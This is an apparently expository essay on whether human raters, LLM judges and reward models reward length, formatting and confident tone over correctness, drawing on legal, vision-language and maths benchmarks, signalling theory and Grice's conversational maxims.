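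The comparison between writers uses only two families of models. If Sonnet's answers covered slightly fewer points than Luna's, a small reward for length could have made up the difference. No human marked the answers. The judges gave all six writers' essays nearly the same score, whatever guidance the judges had, so the essays provide little evidence.

The marking guide probably matters too. When Lin withheld both the criteria and the official answers for twelve of the questions, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks and agreement between judges fell from 0.880 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Judges who had the official answers but not the criteria were about as reliable as those with the full guide. People who compare chatbot answers usually have no official answer to check against, so they may reward length where Lin's judges did not.

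### Attorneys comparing legal documents

A longer legal document may well be better, since it can cover exceptions and competing interpretations that a shorter one leaves out. In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising attorneys with a median of ten years' experience compared documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for jurors.

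Yang and colleagues created three levels of quality by instructing the model to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects: depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. The labels therefore describe the quality the model was told to aim for, not a verified result. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent document to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, so the differences were fairly subtle.

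The attorneys chose the document from the higher level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons, but that document was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. The excellent documents were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. We can't tell from these figures how much length influenced the attorneys, although they did choose the shorter document about a third of the time.

Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the difference in length. They kept each excellent document and had the model generate a longer version of the good one. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the good one had 1,450, the target for the longer version was 2,550, so the gap stayed the same size. Twelve of the attorneys returned and made 300 comparisons, which the team matched to the attorneys' earlier judgments.

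| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent document wins when longer | Excellent document wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

In other words, the longer document won 70.3% of the time when it was the excellent one and still won 56.3% when it was the weaker one. To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. With $\ell$ for the part that goes with length and $q$ for everything else,

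$$0.703=0.5+q+\ell,\qquad 0.437=0.5+q-\ell.$$

This gives $\ell=0.133$ and $q=0.070$, so about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the remaining share.

Yang and colleagues stress that this doesn't measure length bias. The longer version of a weaker document may contain more useful analysis, and regenerating it to reach a word count may have changed its quality in other ways. An attorney who cared only about information might therefore have changed their preference too.

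The speed of the comparisons is one reason to doubt that information explains the whole effect. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, enough to read about 480 words at a normal adult speed of 250 words a minute. In more than half of the original pairs, the documents differed in length by more than that. The attorneys compared the same three documents in pairs, so they didn't have to read everything again for each comparison. Even so, Yang and colleagues suggest that the speed may partly come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

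The size of the gap in length also made little difference. The attorneys chose the higher-level document 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. If they were rewarding extra content, we might expect 1,000 extra words to give a document a bigger advantage than 100 would. Yang and colleagues think the attorneys may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was.

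The attorneys also scored documents against checklists that legal experts had written for each task. The higher-level document won on these scores only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half a win. About three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, so the extra length seldom raised the score. The checklists may have missed qualities like strategic judgment, which experienced lawyers can recognise but find hard to list. If so, the attorneys valued the longer documents mostly for qualities other than the specific points that a checklist records.

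A cleaner experiment would lengthen the weaker document only by restating what it already contains. If attorneys still switched to it, added information couldn't be the reason.

### Detailed answers that are wrong

Even when raters respond to information, they may not check whether it is true. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge answers to questions about images. In one example, a user asks for the name of the park in a photograph. One answer correctly explains that the name isn't visible. The other gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judging model picked the answer with the invented name, although it answered correctly when the researchers asked it the question directly.

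Zou and colleagues use "informativeness" to mean how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. They had GPT-4o judge which of two answers was more informative, without showing it the image. They then divided the pairs by whether people had preferred the more or the less informative answer, and checked how often various judges agreed with those preferences.

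As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs in which they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of the others. Zou and colleagues call this gap of 59 percentage points informativeness bias. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's overall agreement only from 66.5% to 65.5%. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with them slightly more often than GPT-4o did with the image.

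Length explains only part of the gap. When Zou and colleagues made a version of the benchmark in which the two answers were nearly equal in length, the gap shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge could therefore still prefer a detailed false answer to a plain true one even if a developer completely removed the influence of length.

In their measure, Zou and colleagues treat the human choices as correct and assume that people chose the less informative answer because it was more accurate. Some people may have chosen it because it was shorter, or by mistake. Favouring the more informative answer can also be sensible for a judge that can't check the facts, just as using length is sensible for a hurried rater, but it becomes a bias when the judge could have checked.

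Some evidence suggests that model judges can agree with people more often if they first check the answers for errors. Zou and colleagues had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrections into a single reference, and then compare the original answers with that reference. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 26.3% to 45.3% on pairs where people had preferred the less informative answer, and from 85.3% to 90.1% on the others. The judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may need less help.

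A simpler remedy was to have GPT-4o use its own answer to the question as the reference. Its agreement then rose to 31.8% on the pairs in which people had preferred the less informative answer, but fell to 80.7% on the others, because it had started to reject true details that its own answer didn't mention. Readers are right to value extra information when it is true, so a good judge has to check whether the added details are true.

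### Correct solutions at two lengths

School mathematics problems allow a more controlled test, because an explanation can grow longer without the solution becoming any more correct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used GSM8K, a collection of such problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, attempt each problem 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect attempt. Then they had the model expand the correct one. This gave three solutions to each problem:

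| Solution | Average words |
|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 171 |
| Incorrect | 184 |
| Correct and verbose | 477 |

They measured how often each of five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one. A reward model that scored solutions only on correctness would do equally well both times.

None of the five did, but they differed in direction. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a language model from before the era of chatbots, performed at chance when the correct solution was concise but usually scored the correct solution above the incorrect one when it was verbose. Since the reward model couldn't tell right from wrong at similar lengths, its apparent success with the verbose solutions must have come from the added text.

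Several newer reward models, which rank among the best available, did worse with the verbose solutions. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length, and they sometimes score a short wrong solution above a long correct one. For example, if a reward model gives 1 point for a correct result and deducts 0.4 points for every 100 words, the concise correct solution scores 1.05 points higher than the incorrect one, but the verbose correct solution, which is 293 words longer than the incorrect one, scores 0.17 points lower.

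Some penalty for verbosity may be reasonable. If two solutions are both correct, most readers would probably prefer 171 words to 477. A small model may have introduced mistakes while expanding the solutions, and a reward model should penalize those mistakes. But no reader is better off with the wrong solution than with a longer one that is still correct.

This test can also contradict a simple correlation between length and score. Skywork-Llama-8B is one of the newer models that penalise verbose solutions, yet its scores had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers many kinds of request. A developer who saw only that correlation might conclude that the model favours long answers and add a length penalty, which would make the model even more likely to prefer a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

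## Whether polish makes an answer better or only seem better

Headings, lists, smooth sentences and a confident tone can raise a rater's opinion of an answer in three ways. They can make the content easier to find and understand, which makes the answer better for its reader. They can suggest that the writer took care, which is evidence about the quality of the parts the rater can't check. Or they can make the text pleasant to read, which the rater may mistake for quality. A preference for polish is a bias if it comes from this mistake, or if the rater trusts signs of care more than is warranted.

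### The same four facts in three layouts

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about storing bread. It could give four facts in a paragraph:

> Bread goes stale mainly because its starch recrystallises. This happens fastest just above freezing, so a loaf goes stale sooner in the fridge than in a cupboard. The process almost stops in the freezer.

It could give them as a list:

> - Bread goes stale mainly because its starch recrystallises.
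> - Starch recrystallises fastest just above freezing.
> - A loaf goes stale sooner in the fridge than in a cupboard.
> - In the freezer, a loaf hardly goes stale.

Or it could write a small report:

> **Cause**
> Bread goes stale mainly because its starch recrystallises.
>
> **Temperature**
> Starch recrystallises fastest just above freezing.
>
> **Fridge**
> A loaf goes stale sooner in the fridge than in a cupboard.
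>
> **Freezer**
> In the freezer, a loaf hardly goes stale.

The paragraph and the list have 34 words each, and the report has 38. The report is best for someone who only wants to know whether to freeze a loaf. They can read the four headings and the last sentence, which is 12 words, while someone reading the paragraph in order has to read to the end.

Another user may wonder why the fridge, which keeps most food fresh, is bad for bread. The paragraph suits this user better because the word "so" connects the effect of temperature with the fridge. The list and the report leave out that word, and the reader has to work out the connection.

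At 250 words a minute, reading 12 words instead of 34 saves about five seconds, so the headings hardly matter here. They matter more in a long answer. If it has 25 sections of 40 words, each under a one-word heading, reading everything takes about four minutes, but reading the headings and one section takes about 16 seconds.

These figures come from counting words, but readers also skim paragraphs. Measuring the real benefit would take a test like the earlier one with the radiator instructions, comparing how quickly and how well readers use the same text in different layouts.

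### Ease of reading and the halo effect

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily someone takes in information. A sentence in black type on white paper is easier to read than the same sentence in pale yellow, though it is no more likely to be true. Schwarz (2018) explains that people judge whether something is beautiful or true partly by how easily they process it. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, cite experiments in which people liked things more, and more often thought statements true, when they found them easy to perceive. They refer readers to a 2009 review by Alter and Oppenheimer for the many other mental processes that create a feeling of ease.

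Wänke and Hansen allow that using this feeling of ease as a guide may be rational. People find a statement easier to process when they have met it before. If most of the statements they meet are true, familiarity is some evidence of truth. But a good layout can also make a new, false statement easy to read.

Fluency also affects judgments more by how it compares with what a person expected than by its absolute level. Neatness may therefore influence raters who see a neat answer beside a plain one more than users who see only one answer, although this is an inference from general findings, not a result about chatbots.

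The halo effect is a related error, in which an overall impression of something affects judgments of its separate qualities. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found something like it among crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. They checked news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. In some pairs, the researchers replaced one answer with one the same model had written to a different request.

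The swapped answers were obviously irrelevant, and the crowdworkers marked them down for this. But swapping an answer doesn't make its facts less accurate, and the instructions told the crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. They still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the swapped answers. They did not report more repetition or refusals.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early opinion of an answer and then judge its details to match. In this test, the bad impression came from irrelevance rather than poor presentation, but asking raters to score accuracy and style separately may still not produce separate judgments.

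### Confident tone and factual errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested tone directly. They told five language models of the time to answer in an assertive tone, in a cautious tone, or with no instruction about style, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. Since the instruction might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers carefully checked a sample of answers themselves. This table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

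| Instructed tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order to the researchers. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most.

The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay came to over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for several kinds of error. They may have relied on tone because they couldn't check everything.

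Complex language did not widen the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers as an assertive tone did. The crowdworkers found errors in 5.1% of answers in simple language and 4.4% of answers in complex language, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in both cases.

The researchers checked 300 answers across five styles, about 60 per style if divided evenly, so a few errors more or less would change their percentages noticeably. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The finding that crowdworkers reported fewer errors in assertive answers is more secure, although the researchers found no sign that those answers were more accurate.

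Confidence helps a reader when it tracks accuracy, because an answer that is firm about settled facts and tentative about doubtful claims shows the reader where to be careful. An instruction to sound knowledgeable makes the model firm about everything, so its tone no longer shows which claims are doubtful.

### What teachers and examiners reward

Polish can also affect how teachers judge an essay's content. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which trainee teachers gave lower grades to essays with mistakes in punctuation, grammar and spelling, even though they were told to grade only the content. In another study, such mistakes lowered the marks of good essays even on criteria that covered only content.

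Length is harder to interpret. Fleckenstein and colleagues analysed 2,389 English essays that secondary students in Germany and Switzerland had written in 30 minutes. Trained raters had scored the essays from 0 to 5. Students' English proficiency and background factors such as gender and general cognitive ability explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%. If two students were otherwise similar, the one whose essay was 82 words longer (one standard deviation) would be expected to score about 0.3 points higher.

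This could be a bias, but the measures of proficiency were a school grade, reading and listening tests, and the students' own view of their writing. A student who develops an argument well may write more and deserve a higher score without doing better on any of these.

The team then gave 84 trainee teachers essays of three lengths at each of three levels of quality, defined by the trained raters' scores. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11, the medium ones 2.78 and the long ones 2.70. The difference was largest among the weakest essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

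The trainees may have penalised length unfairly, or the trained raters may have rewarded it. If the trained raters did, a long essay with a score of 2 would be worse in other respects than a short essay with the same score, and the trainees would have been right to mark it lower. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that the trainees were less biased than the trained raters, but the experiment can't rule this out because its only measure of quality is the trained raters' scores. The researchers cite two studies in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores did, so training doesn't necessarily remove the influence of length.

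The time limit gives one reason to reward length in this exam. Writing 400 words in a foreign language in half an hour is hard for a student who has to search for each word, so a long essay is some evidence of fluency. The same essay would be weaker evidence if the student had a week to write it.

### When polish is evidence of care

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how effort can make a signal informative. In his model, employers can't see how able applicants are, but they can see who has a degree. A degree takes more effort for less able people. If the higher wage for graduates is worth that effort only to the able, only they will get degrees, and employers can rely on degrees as a sign of ability even if the courses teach nothing useful.

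The same reasoning applies to a well-organised report. Suppose a writer who knows the subject can organise one in 20 minutes, while a writer who doesn't needs 90 minutes to work out what belongs where. If making a good impression is worth an hour's work to each of them, only the first will do it. In general, polish separates the two writers when

$$c_{\text{knows}} < B < c_{\text{doesn't know}},$$

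where $B$ is the benefit of making a good impression and each $c$ is a writer's cost of polishing. The difference in cost is what makes polish informative. If the work took both writers 20 minutes, both would do it, and a reader could learn nothing from the result.

With a language model, writers can produce a neat report in seconds whether or not they know the subject. Suppose half of all writers know their subject, and before language models, 90% of those who did and 30% of those who didn't wrote neat reports. A neat report would then come from a knowledgeable writer 75% of the time. If language models raise the two shares to 99% and 97%, this falls to about 50.5%, hardly better than a coin toss. The neat report may still be easier to use, but it is no longer useful evidence that its writer understood the subject.

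Someone could reply that good formatting still requires understanding. Anyone can put a bullet point before every sentence, but it takes some knowledge to put steps in the right order or to choose table rows that compare the things that matter. In the bread example, a writer who grouped the second and third facts under the heading "Why not the fridge?" would have to see that one explains the other.

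This is a good reply for that kind of formatting, but the reader has to read closely to see whether the structure fits the content. Someone who only notices a table can't tell whether it is well chosen or has false entries, and a language model can produce either kind. Formatting can also hide a lack of understanding, because a writer who doesn't know how the four facts about bread are connected can still list them.

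### Rhetoric and evidence

If a model can produce polish regardless of what it knows, its prose may sound weightier than the evidence justifies. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tried to measure this in 225 argumentative texts. Experts had written a third of them, other people another third, and recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rest. A language model marked rhetorical devices and expressions of uncertainty in each text, and Bakhshi combined the counts into a score:

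$$\delta=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_p}{\varepsilon_g+1}$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of rhetorical devices per sentence. Genuine expressions of uncertainty, $\varepsilon_g$, such as "may" and "some studies suggest", limit a claim or point to evidence. Performed hesitancy, $\varepsilon_p$, only sounds uncertain. The score averaged 0.017 for texts by models, 0.012 for texts by non-experts and 0.009 for texts by experts.

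Bakhshi concludes that the models' rhetoric exceeds what they have grounds to claim, but the component counts suggest only that the models used a different mix of rhetorical devices from the experts and more empty hedging. The models used more groups of three parallel phrases (7.1 per text against the experts' 3.7) and fewer rhetorical questions (2.3 against 5.6), so the two devices combined were about equally common in both sets of texts. Performed hesitancy, the empty hedging, was twice as common in the models' texts, which is enough to account for most of the difference in the score.

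Even the hedging may partly reflect the models' instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks these instructions reduced performed hesitancy, but they could just as well have encouraged it. Bakhshi also didn't fully check the automatic marking against human judgments. More importantly, no one compared the texts' claims with the evidence for them, so the score can't show which claims went beyond that evidence.

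The experts also tended to concentrate their rhetorical devices in parts of a text, while the models spread them more evenly. Emphasis helps readers find the main points if the writer saves it for those points, but not if it appears everywhere.

### Polished wrong answers against plain right ones

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether polish can outweigh correctness in a reward model's scores. It pairs right and wrong answers in general chat, mathematics, programming and safety. GPT-4o produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. A reward model should score the right answer higher regardless of either answer's style.

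One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about a cat in a sealed box. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct statement that the experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same statement with the wrong term, "entanglement". Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong statement raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its 0.18 lead over the correct statement implies a 54% chance that a rater would prefer the wrong one.

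The team paired every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer, then grouped the nine comparisons by which answer had the more elaborate style. The table shows how often each of two reward models scored the right answer higher. The first model had the best overall result in 2024. The second is much larger, and its figures come from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*.

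| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well in all three columns. These two did much better when style favoured the right answer, and no better than chance, or hardly better, when it favoured the wrong one. More recent tests still show the problem. *BiasReducer* (Liu et al., 2026) tested five small reward models on the pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborate, and the models scored between 44.6% and 60.0%.

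Some of these failures may be defensible. In the chat questions, the concise right answers averaged 40 tokens, while the formatted wrong ones averaged 489. A long answer with one factual error might help a reader more than a single correct sentence. That defense doesn't apply to a mathematics problem with a wrong result, yet the Skywork model did worse in mathematics than in chat. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, the model chose the right one in only 28.4% of mathematics pairs and 30.7% of programming pairs.

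The benchmark also can't separate the effect of layout from that of length. GPT-4o was supposed to remove only the formatting when it made the plain versions, but in the safety questions the right answers shrank from 385 tokens to 172. (Estimates of how much formatting alone affects votes on Arena appear in "Whether corrections for length remove a bias or remove quality".)

The mathematics questions also provide a small test of the signalling argument. The team had GPT-4o attempt each problem several times, then picked one right and one wrong solution. If writing a full solution were harder for the model when it was mistaken, the wrong solutions should have been shorter. Including formatting, right and wrong solutions both averaged 720 tokens.

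## Grice's maxims as a standard for how much to say

A judge has to decide how much a request calls for before calling an answer verbose. The judge can't rely on ratings for this when the dispute is about whether raters reward too much length. The philosopher H. P. Grice, writing about ordinary conversation, provided a standard that doesn't depend on ratings.

Grice (1975) observes in *Logic and Conversation* that people who talk to each other usually share some purpose, even if only to pass the time. His cooperative principle is that each speaker should contribute what that purpose requires at that stage of the conversation. He then lists more specific rules, which he calls maxims, in four groups.

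Grice's maxims of Quantity concern how much information a speaker gives. The first is "Make your contribution as informative as is required", where the current purposes of the exchange determine what is required. The second is not to make it more informative than that. Manner concerns how the speaker puts things, and its maxims are to avoid obscurity, avoid ambiguity, be brief and be orderly. Quality concerns truth, and its maxims are not to say what one believes is false or what one lacks adequate evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant."

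Grice explains the maxim of Quantity with an example about mending a car. If the mechanic needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, not two or six. Similarly, how much an answer should say depends on what the user is trying to do, so the maxims don't set a word count. By this standard, a rater who prefers the longer answer may be right for some requests and wrong for others.

Grice thought people do follow the maxims, but he also wanted to show that they should. He argued that anyone who cares about giving and receiving information has an interest in conversations that follow them, though he was not certain he could prove it. If he is right, the argument also covers a chatbot's answers, because it rests on what the listener needs.

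### What extra information implies

Listeners assume that a speaker is following the maxims, which lets them infer things the speaker hasn't stated, which Grice calls implicatures. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Nobody had asked about prison, so the listener looks for a reason to mention it, and may conclude that the friend is the sort of person who might steal.

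Saying too little has a similar effect. A teacher who writes a reference for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance conveys that the student is bad at philosophy.

Grice was less sure about the maxim against saying too much. He considered the objection that extra information only wastes time, and replied that it can also raise side issues and mislead listeners into thinking the speaker had some point in providing it. He also suspected that the maxim was unnecessary because "Be relevant" already rules out extra information.

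One of Grice's examples applies directly to long answers. Someone asks whether a claim is true, and the speaker says that it is, adds that it is certain, and gives the evidence. The listener may then wonder whether the speaker is really so sure, or whether the matter is controversial. Extra support can therefore make a correct answer less convincing.

Repetition, such as a closing summary that restates the answer, breaks the maxim of brevity. It doesn't break the maxim against being too informative, because it adds no information. A developer who wants to remove padding is therefore enforcing a different maxim from one who wants to remove unneeded facts, even if both describe their aim as shorter answers.

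### Conflicts between the maxims and two rival accounts

The maxims can conflict. In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than the questioner needs, but the speaker doesn't know the town and would have to guess. Grice explains the vague reply by supposing that the speaker put evidence ahead of detail. He also remarks that we criticise a long-winded person more mildly than a liar. The vision-language judges wrongly put detail ahead of evidence when they preferred an invented park name to an honest "the name isn't visible".

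Other conflicts are harder to settle. A precise answer may need technical words that its reader finds obscure, while a plain explanation takes more words. Grice gives no general rule for weighing clarity against brevity.

The linguist Laurence Horn reduced the maxims other than Quality to two opposing principles that limit each other in *Toward a New Taxonomy for Pragmatic Inference* (1984). The Q-principle is to say enough, or as much as you can, because the listener wants everything spelled out. The R-principle is to say no more than you must, which saves the speaker effort.

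Two sentences that Grice had already discussed show the difference. If someone says "I went into a house yesterday", we assume it wasn't their own, because otherwise they would have said so. This is Horn's Q-principle, by which the listener takes silence to mean that there was no more to say. If someone says "I broke a finger yesterday", we assume the finger was theirs. Here the listener relies on Horn's R-principle and fills in the usual case. Horn adds that an unusually long wording suggests an unusual situation. Grice's example is a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" corresponding to the score of a song, which implies that the performance was terrible.

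Horn's account is harder to apply to a language model. Horn bases the R-principle on the speaker's saving of effort, but a model saves almost none by writing less. A developer who wants short answers has to justify them by the effort they save the reader instead.

In *Relevance* (1986), Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson replace all of Grice's maxims with one idea. A remark is more relevant the more it changes what the listener believes, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Someone who speaks to us implies that the remark is worth our effort. A fact the reader already knows makes an answer less relevant, because it takes effort to read and changes little of what the reader believes. A surprising fact may be worth a whole paragraph because it changes the reader's beliefs more.

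Sperber and Wilson's account explains why the right length depends on the reader as well as the question. However, they treat effect and effort as things people compare but generally can't measure, so two raters who disagree about a long answer could both appeal to the account.

### Turning the maxims into exact rules

A computer program needs a more exact standard than Grice's maxims. *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* (Dale and Reiter, 1994) examines the small task of writing a phrase, such as "the black dog", that lets someone pick out one object among several. Because the purpose is fixed, we can say that a phrase contains enough information if it fits the intended object and nothing else in view, and we can therefore also define when it contains too much.

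On the strictest reading, the program must use as few properties as possible. Dale and Reiter call this Full Brevity. The obvious way to find the shortest phrase is to try every single property, then every pair, and so on. If the object has $n_a$ known properties and the shortest phrase uses $n_l$ of them, the number of phrases to check is about

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}\frac{n_a!}{i!\,(n_a-i)!}$$

With 10 properties and a phrase that uses three, this is 10 + 45 + 120 = 175. With 20 properties and a phrase that uses four, it is over 6,000, and with 50 properties and a phrase that uses five, it is over two million. Computer scientists class the problem as NP-hard, which means no one knows a method that is fast in every case. A modern computer could easily check two million short phrases, but a full answer has vastly more possible contents than a phrase about a dog.

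A cheaper method repeatedly adds whichever property excludes the most remaining objects. It doesn't always find the shortest phrase. Dale and Reiter give an example with seven cups, where the program has to describe the first one:

| Cup | Size | Colour | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | red | plastic |
| 2 | small | red | plastic |
| 3 | small | red | paper |
| 4 | medium | red | paper |
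| 5 | large | green | paper |
| 6 | large | blue | paper |
| 7 | large | blue | plastic |

"Plastic" excludes four cups, while "large" and "red" exclude three each, so the program starts with "plastic". It still needs both other words and ends up with "the large red plastic cup", although "the large red cup" would be enough. A method Reiter had proposed earlier would go back over the phrase and delete "plastic".

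Dale and Reiter eventually recommended a program that does even less. It goes through the intended object's properties in a fixed order, adds each one that excludes at least one object not yet excluded, and stops when only the intended object is left. It never deletes a property, even if later ones make it unnecessary, so the finished phrase may not be the shortest possible. This amounts to a weaker rule, that speakers should not go out of their way to add detail.

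Dale and Reiter chose this rule partly because people seem to speak this way. In a typical experiment, people saw a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, and had to identify the bird. They generally said "the white bird", though "the bird" would have been enough. They may have started talking before looking at everything, or may have thought that mentioning the colour would make the bird easier to spot. Dale and Reiter pass on a colleague's warning that pictures made for an experiment may draw unusual attention to properties like colour.

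The weaker rule still excludes some detail. If there is only one table in a room, "Sit by the brown wooden table" breaks the rule, because neither adjective rules out another table, and the listener may wonder why the colour matters. "Sit by the newly painted table" is fine if the speaker also wants to warn the listener not to touch it.

Speakers often include redundant words, so Dale and Reiter conclude that listeners can't always read a meaning into them, and that we shouldn't take the maxims too literally. A rater who marks an answer down for every unnecessary clause is therefore stricter than ordinary conversation requires. But a writer can revise before anyone reads the text. A language model, like a speaker, produces words in order and can't take them back, though developers can have it draft an answer before it writes the version the user reads.

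### One question answered at three lengths

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Can I freeze cooked rice?" The shortest answer is one word:

> Yes.

A second answer has 35 words:

> Yes. Cool it and get it into the freezer within an hour of cooking, because bacteria that survive boiling can grow in warm rice. Reheat it until it is steaming hot all the way through.

A third has 113:

> Yes, you can definitely freeze cooked rice, and food safety experts agree that it is safe. Rice is a staple food for more than half the world's population, and both white and brown rice freeze well. Cool the rice and get it into the freezer within an hour of cooking, because bacteria that survive boiling can grow in warm rice. Use a BPA-free container with an airtight lid and write the date on it. Reheat the rice until it is steaming hot all the way through. Frozen rice also works well in stir-fries and soups.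 In short, cooked rice can be frozen, as long as you cool it quickly and reheat it properly.

The one-word answer is true, relevant and brief, and it answers the question as worded. But someone who asks this probably has some rice and plans to eat it later. The answer is not informative enough for that purpose, because they might leave the rice on the counter all afternoon before freezing it. They might even take the bare "Yes" to mean that no precautions are needed.

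The 35-word answer adds the two precautions and a reason for the first. A strict editor could cut the reason, since the reader can follow the instruction without it, but it helps someone who has left the rice out for three hours and wonders whether the limit matters.

The longest answer contains everything in the 35-word one, but the other 78 words break several maxims. The remark about the world's population is irrelevant. "Definitely" and the appeal to experts may suggest that someone disputes the point, as in Grice's example of the speaker who offers too much evidence. "BPA-free", which refers to a chemical in some plastics, comes between two safety instructions and may lead the reader to think an ordinary tub would make the rice dangerous. The answer's last sentence repeats what the reader has just read.

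The date label and the tip about soups are harder to judge. Some readers would welcome them, and the maxims allow them if the user also wanted to know how to store and use the rice.

With a different purpose, the ranking changes. A cook who writes "I know how to store rice safely, I just want to know whether it freezes" needs only "Yes." A volunteer preparing a notice for a shared kitchen needs the date label as much as the time limit. (Experiments on the best length for different tasks are the subject of "How the best length depends on the task".)

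### Objections to applying the maxims to chatbots

A chatbot often doesn't know why the user is asking. The rice question could come from the cook or the volunteer, so "as is required" seems to give no guidance. Grice observes that people often give information, like money, without knowing how the recipient will use it. He suggests including a detail if it would let the listener answer a wide variety of likely follow-up questions.

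A rough calculation gives this a more definite form. Let $p$ be the chance that a reader needs a detail, $b$ the time that having it saves such a reader, and $c$ the time it takes to read. The detail is worth including if

$$p\,b>c.$$

The sentence about cooling the rice has 23 words and takes about 5.5 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. If a reader who needed it would otherwise spend 30 seconds asking, it is worth including when about one reader in five needs it. But a reader who needs the warning may not know to ask and could fall ill, so it is worth including even if far fewer readers need it. The remark about the world's population helps hardly anyone who asks this question.

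A company that builds a product on a model may also have better information about an answer's purpose than the model has. OpenAI describes several ways for developers to control length, including a verbosity setting, written instructions, examples and a token limit. The token limit is the crudest of these, since it can cut an answer off before it is complete.

Grice's maxims are less helpful when the purpose of a conversation isn't to exchange information. Grice admits that he wrote them as if that were always the purpose, and that this is too narrow. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day may want company more than facts, and a longer reply may show attention even if it contains nothing new.

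Another objection is that readers, unlike listeners, can skip what they don't need, such as the sentence about the world's population. Skimming does reduce the time that extra text takes, and headings can reduce it further, as in the bread example. But readers can skip safely only if they can tell what to skip. The warning about cooling comes 36 words into the longest answer, so a reader who stopped after the first sentence would miss it. Skimming is therefore a better argument for Grice's maxim of order than for unlimited length. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant that would more reliably put the most important information first in advice and how-to answers.

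A speaker can also adjust when a listener nods, looks puzzled or says "I know that", but the writer of an answer has to anticipate what the reader won't understand. Grice noticed the difference when he considered basing the maxims on an understanding between people engaged in a joint task and found that letter writing didn't fit. Dale and Reiter found an example in a transcript of two people assembling garden furniture. The printed instructions gave the length of a bolt in inches, while the two people usually called it "the long bolt". Dale and Reiter suggest that the writers had to be more exact because they couldn't predict what the reader would be looking at.

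This is a good reason for a manual or a report to contain more than a spoken answer. A chatbot falls in between, because the user can't interrupt it mid-sentence but can reply. Grice's principle applies to each stage of an exchange, so a chatbot can leave some details until the user asks for them. It should still include anything the user needs but wouldn't think to ask about. Offering to say more is a common compromise, although the offers can become padding too. OpenAI announced an update in March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" at the end of answers, such as "If you want…".

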